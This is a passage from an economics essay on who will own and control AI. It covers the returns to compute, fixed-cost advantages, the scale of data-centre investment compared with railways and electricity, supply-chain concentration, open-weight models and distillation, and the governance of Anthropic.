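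Their economic argument is more persuasive. Governments now limit taxes partly because high taxes may discourage people from working or starting businesses. Under full automation this reason would disappear, and voters might also think inherited wealth less fair than wealth earned through hard work. Redistribution could therefore be easier than today, as long as voters still controlled the government and owners could not move their capital abroad.

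The order of events therefore matters. Norwegians could decide what to do with their oil money because they controlled their parliament before it arrived. Workers in today's democracies can still vote and strike, and they would be in a stronger position to demand part ownership of AI now than after employers stopped needing them.

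## Returns to compute and the ownership of AI

Workers who want part ownership of AI will have to get it from whoever owns it now. Thousands of British manufacturers bought steam engines, so nobody owned steam power as a whole. AI may be different because the best models need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run them. If only a few companies can afford it, a small number of people could own most of a technology that the whole economy uses.

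### Why more compute makes better models

A language model learns by guessing the next word in a huge collection of text. After each batch of guesses, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that the next guesses are better. A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and more text gives it more to learn from, but both require more calculation. Developers use a rule of thumb, in which "words" includes pieces of words:

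Calculations for training ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words

By this rule, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion words of text needs about 6 × 10^23 calculations.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in compute cut their measure of prediction error by about 11 percent. Two years later researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too big for the amount of text they used, and that smaller models trained on more text could perform better with the same compute. Developers now also use compute to train models on problems with checkable answers and to let them reason for longer before they reply.

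Each improvement of this kind costs ten times as much as the one before. A developer that has spent 100 million dollars on compute must spend 1 billion to cut the error by another 11 percent, and 10 billion to do it again. A small gain in accuracy can still be worth a lot. If a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish the job 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent it will finish 37 percent of the time, and many customers would pay much more for it.

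### Why a fixed cost favours large sellers

A developer pays the fixed cost of training a model once, however many people use it. Each additional customer adds to the cost of running the model, because every answer takes computing time.

Average cost = training cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving one unit

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each unit costs $1. A firm that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, and one that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11. At a price of $5, the large firm would make a profit of $3 billion, while the small firm would lose $6 on every unit.

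The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that where customers care about quality, the leading firms respond to a bigger market by spending more on quality. This can cancel what a small firm gains from market growth. If the small firm sold ten times as many units and training costs stayed the same, its average cost would also fall to 2 dollars. But if the large firm now sells 10 billion units and spends 10 billion dollars on training, its average cost is still 2 dollars, and a small firm that wants to match its model is back at 11. Beyond compute, data and skilled staff also give large developers an advantage, according to work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra cited in Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

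### AI investment and earlier booms

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent 381 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2025, or about 1.2 percent of American GDP, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Their forecasts for 2026 add up to 755 billion dollars, or 2.4 percent. Both percentages are a little too high as measures of American investment in AI, because the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on things like warehouses.

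Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American investment in AI infrastructure will total 10.3 trillion dollars from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year, more than the country spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications during their booms. He calculates it roughly as follows:

1. Work out what a typical data centre campus costs. One that draws 200 megawatts of power needs about 2.2 billion dollars for the buildings, 0.4 billion for power lines and substations, and 5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. The total of 8.2 billion comes to 41 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).
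2. Estimate how much of the planned capacity companies will build. In his central scenario they finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and 117 gigawatts later, and never build another 227.
3. Multiply the capacity by the cost. At 41 billion each, 183 gigawatts cost 7.5 trillion. The remaining 2.8 trillion is roughly what companies will spend by 2032 on campuses they finish afterwards.
4. Divide by the GDP he expects over the eight years.

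The second step is the least certain. The scenario would quadruple the country's current data centre capacity of about 57 gigawatts in several years, even though companies abandon more than two-fifths of their plans. The industry would also need about 3.7 trillion dollars of yearly revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return, according to a Reuters report on the paper quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about 100 billion. If revenue grows much more slowly than 80 percent a year, investors may stop paying for new data centres long before 2032.

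The table gives his most recent available estimate for each boom except canals.

| Boom | Years | Percent of GDP a year | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–90 | 2.24 | September |
| Electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1 | March |
| Interstate highways | 1956–73 | 1.6 | March |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 1.10 | September |
| AI, projected | 2025–32 | 3.63 | September |

*Sources: Van Nieuwerburgh's drafts of March and September 2026, and EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).*

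In his March draft, he had put AI at 2.8 percent, railways at 2.4 percent (for 1865–90) and telecommunications at 0.8 percent. AI ranked first both times, but in March it led railways by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Why the railway estimates vary

Other writers give very different figures for the American railways. In Fortune, the historian Liaquat Ahamed puts the boom of the 1870s at 2 to 3 percent of GDP, while another Fortune article puts the peak at nearly 5 percent. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tunguz gives 6 percent for 1870 alone.

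Much of the gap comes from comparing peaks with averages. If a country spends 1, 2, 6, 2 and 1 percent of GDP on railways in five successive years, the peak is 6 percent and the average is 2.4 percent. Historians also have to reconstruct nineteenth-century GDP from censuses and company records, because nobody measured it at the time.

The estimates also include different things. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh himself warns that he assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His AI figure includes chips, which play much the same role in a data centre as locomotives do on a railway. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without that equipment, his projection for AI would average about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railway figure. AI may or may not turn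 out to be the largest of these booms, but it clearly requires enough investment to keep most companies out.

Less of the money reaches ordinary Americans than these percentages suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data centre boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices doubles the estimate. Railway companies also imported many of their rails, but they had to pay huge numbers of labourers to dig cuttings and lay track.

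### Chips and track

Railway track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and companies still use much of the optical fibre they laid in the 1990s. AI chips go out of date much faster. Kshirsagar's estimate of one to three years is at the low end of the range. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives four to six years for the chips and 30 to 35 years for the equipment that converts their power.

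A company with 100 billion dollars of chips that last five years has to spend 20 billion a year to keep the same capacity. If it owned 100 billion dollars of track that lasted 40 years, it would need only 2.5 billion. The higher replacement cost of chips favours companies with large, steady profits from other businesses, such as advertising or online shopping. Kshirsagar expects that only these companies could keep buying chips after a crash.

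But short-lived chips also weaken the leaders' advantage over new companies. In the 1890s a new railway company had to compete with lines that were already paid for and would last for decades. A company that enters the AI industry in 2031 will face rivals who are replacing most of their chips too. The new company will still need a great deal of money, but the leaders' spending in 2026 will protect them less than old track protected the established railways.

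### The few companies that can pay

Even the richest companies are starting to need more cash than their businesses bring in. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five big spenders to invest more than 800 billion dollars in 2026, exceeding that cash for the first time. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, also describe a shift from paying with cash to borrowing.

Lenders trust these five companies because they have good credit ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public ratings in March 2026, so they got much of their computing power through contracts with the big cloud companies, in effect using those companies' credit. A new developer therefore needs one of a handful of sponsors, as well as a good idea and skilled researchers. Wachter and Wachter count five smaller builders of data centres, including xAI and CoreWeave, which together spent about 38 billion dollars in 2025,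 a tenth of what the five giants spent.

### Concentration in the supply chain

Akimitsu compares the layers of the AI industry using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is calculated by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

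| Layer | Index | Number of equal firms that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

*Source: Akimitsu. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.*

Concentration rises further up the supply chain. About a dozen companies supply the leading models, but three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Further up still, China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips.

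The low scores for models and cloud computing are only partly reassuring. Three firms with 21 percent each and 37 with 1 percent each would score only 1,360, although the three together would have almost two-thirds of the market. The index also measures each layer separately, so it misses ownership across layers. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so some of the dozen model developers share their profits with the companies that rent them computers. A model's share of use is also a poor guide to its share of profits.

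The high scores, on the other hand, are more relevant to the power of governments than to private fortunes. ASML and TSMC have many shareholders around the world, and neither company decides what people do with AI. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing an input altogether rather than paying more for it. If packaging accounts for 5 percent of a server's cost, doubling its price makes the server only 5 percent more expensive, but the server can't be made without it. A government that can stop the sale of such an input therefore has power over every country that needs it. The United States has used this power by persuading the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

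Not all of these bottlenecks are permanent. Gallium, for example, occurs in aluminium ore in many countries, and China dominates production because it built the refineries. Other countries could build their own. But it may be decades before anyone can match ASML.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A more worrying possibility is that the leading company uses its AI to speed up research, builds a better AI, and pulls further ahead each time. How this affects its lead depends on what we mean by a lead.

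Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and both progress at the same speed. A then builds a system that doubles the speed of its research. In the next six months, A makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace, while B makes six months' worth. A's lead has doubled to a year's worth of progress. But B has now reached the point where A built its system. If B can build one too, its research also speeds up, and it reaches A's current position in another six months.

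Faster research makes a lead more valuable without making it last longer. If later systems make research eight times as fast, a six-month lead will equal four years of progress at the old pace. That could be enough for the leader to take most of the market, or to break into a rival's computers, before the rival catches up.

The delay grows only if A has another advantage over B. A might use its profits to buy chips that B can't get, or keep its best system secret so that nobody can learn from it. Other forces shorten the delay. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, and a discovery is usually easier to repeat once you know that it works.

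Research also has slow steps that better software can't skip. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests computer code, made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Total training time fell by only 1 percent, because the rest of the process took as long as before. AI systems now do much more of the research, but testing their ideas still requires training models, which takes time and chips. This slows every company, but has the least effect on the one with the most chips.

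### Rivals, falling prices and downloadable models

For now, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of similar strength, and Meta and several Chinese companies are not far behind. Competition and better methods have cut prices quickly. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million words or word pieces in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

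The cost of matching any given model falls too. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, matching a model that costs 1 billion dollars today will cost about 125 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper, and dozens of companies could afford that. Staying at the frontier still gets more expensive, so we should expect the very best AI to have few owners and AI that is good enough for most office work to have many.

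The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest private ones. Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, because a customer who finds the price too high can switch to a slightly worse model and pay only to run it. In the earlier example, a small firm that downloaded a model would have no training cost, so its average cost would be the 1 dollar it takes to serve each unit, which is less than the large firm's.

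Distillation is another way to avoid much of the fixed cost. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. At $10 per million words, a million answers of 1,000 words each would cost only about $10,000. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its large R1 model to train six smaller ones, starting from open-weight models by Meta and Alibaba. The small models became much better at mathematics and coding. DeepSeek distilled its own model, but a company can do the same with a rival's. OpenAI's terms of service forbid this, though it is hard to tell a customer who is distilling a model from one who just uses it heavily.

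All these forces have limits. An open-weight model still needs chips, so a cloud company may earn money each time someone runs it. David Widder and colleagues, whom Akimitsu cites, argue that talk of "open" AI hides this dependence. Developers can also stop releasing their models at any time. Imitators can't copy a system they have no access to, so a leader that feared distillation might keep its best model for its own research. Doing so would be safest for the leader when research feedback made its lead most valuable.

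Price wars may not last, either. If two firms each sell 500 million units in the earlier example, both have an average cost of 3 dollars, but any price above 1 dollar covers the cost of serving another customer. They could end up in a price war like the one among the American railways, which ended theirs by agreeing on rates and merging.

I expect these forces to keep ordinary AI services cheap for some years, but they do much less to prevent one company from taking the lead in the most advanced AI.

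### Who owns AI companies and who controls them

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It had raised 81.3 billion dollars the day before, the most ever raised in a first sale of shares. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a calculation by the financier Steven Rattner that about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth 433 billion dollars at the end of the first day. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had 432 billion in total. The next day the shares fell by 8.5 percent, which brought the value of the founders' and employees' holdings below the families' total.

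These are huge fortunes, but William Vanderbilt's was larger relative to the economy. His 200 million dollars in 1885 was about 0.3 percent of the nation's wealth as measured by the 1890 census. American households now own about 185 trillion dollars, according to the Federal Reserve, and the combined stakes of all 5,300 people at Anthropic are just over 0.2 percent of that. Elon Musk has passed Vanderbilt by this measure. He became the first trillionaire when SpaceX listed its shares in June, and 1 trillion dollars is about 0.5 percent of household wealth. But much of his fortune came from cars, rockets and satellites rather than AI.

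People with pensions may soon own a little of Anthropic through a fund, but almost none of them will have a say in how it is run. According to an October 2026 article in Fortune, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else. Outside shareholders share in the profits, but they can't outvote the founders or choose most of the directors.

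Samuel Insull and his rivals needed several layers of holding companies to control a power company while investing little money. Anthropic's founders can keep their majority of votes without owning any particular amount of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would make wealth less concentrated but leave control unchanged. A study of top wealth shares would therefore not show that control was as concentrated as before.

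Control by a few people is not necessarily worse than control by shareholders. Shareholders might push a company to release a dangerous model because a rival has released one, and a trust whose members do not profit can refuse. But it matters who can remove the people in charge if they use their power badly. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended, and neither rule gives the public a vote.

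Companies can use data centres that others own. In October 2025 Meta sold 80 percent of its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl for 2.5 billion dollars. The company they jointly own then borrowed about 27 billion dollars to build it. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta is the only tenant and can leave every four years, but it must make up the difference if the building then sells for less than a guaranteed amount. Meta has the use of a site costing 30 billion dollars, while its remaining 20 percent stake is worth about 0.6 billion.

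Much of the money for such deals comes from pension funds, insurers and bond funds, so ordinary savers already own part of AI's infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh suggests that these investments could partly protect households that lose jobs to AI. The protection is weak because a bond pays a fixed amount however profitable AI becomes, and savers could still lose money if AI does badly. If AI does extremely well, most of the gain goes to shareholders, including founders and early employees, who often got their shares before the public could buy any.

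### What happened with electricity

Electricity generation once had similar economics. Bigger power stations produced cheaper power, and the company with the most customers could build the biggest station. Few people owned power stations, and most areas ended up with one supplier, yet electricity became cheap enough for almost everyone to afford. American households paid about 6 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1930 and less than 3 cents in 1950, while prices in general rose by more than two-fifths.

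Electricity is the most hopeful precedent for AI, since it suggests that narrow ownership doesn't have to keep people from the benefits. State regulators helped by limiting profits and requiring companies to serve everyone in their area. Technical progress helped at least as much, and eventually weakened the case for monopoly. In 1976 the economists Laurits Christensen and William Greene found that by 1970 most American electricity came from companies that had little to gain from growing larger. If the returns to compute run out in the same way, smaller AI developers will be able to catch up.

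AI would be much harder to regulate this way. A power company served one area, so a state commission could inspect its costs and set its rates. A model developer can sell to the whole world from a few data centres, and no single government represents all its customers. A kilowatt-hour is also the same whoever makes it, while AI models differ in quality. Power stations lasted 40 or 50 years, which gave regulators time to work out a fair return on them. AI models change every few months, so a model could be obsolete before a commission that took two years had set its price.

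A factory that bought cheap power kept the profit from its own skill, because the electricity company could not copy what the factory did. Kshirsagar's warning about cloud companies competing with their customers applies to AI developers too. A developer could sell a law firm access to its model and then offer legal advice itself.

Cheap electricity also helped people who used it in their work. A seamstress with an electric sewing machine could make more clothes and earn more. Cheap AI does the same for a translator as long as customers still want a translator. If they use the model directly instead, low prices help the customers, but the translator needs another source of income. A share in the company that owns the model would then be worth more to her than a discount on using it.
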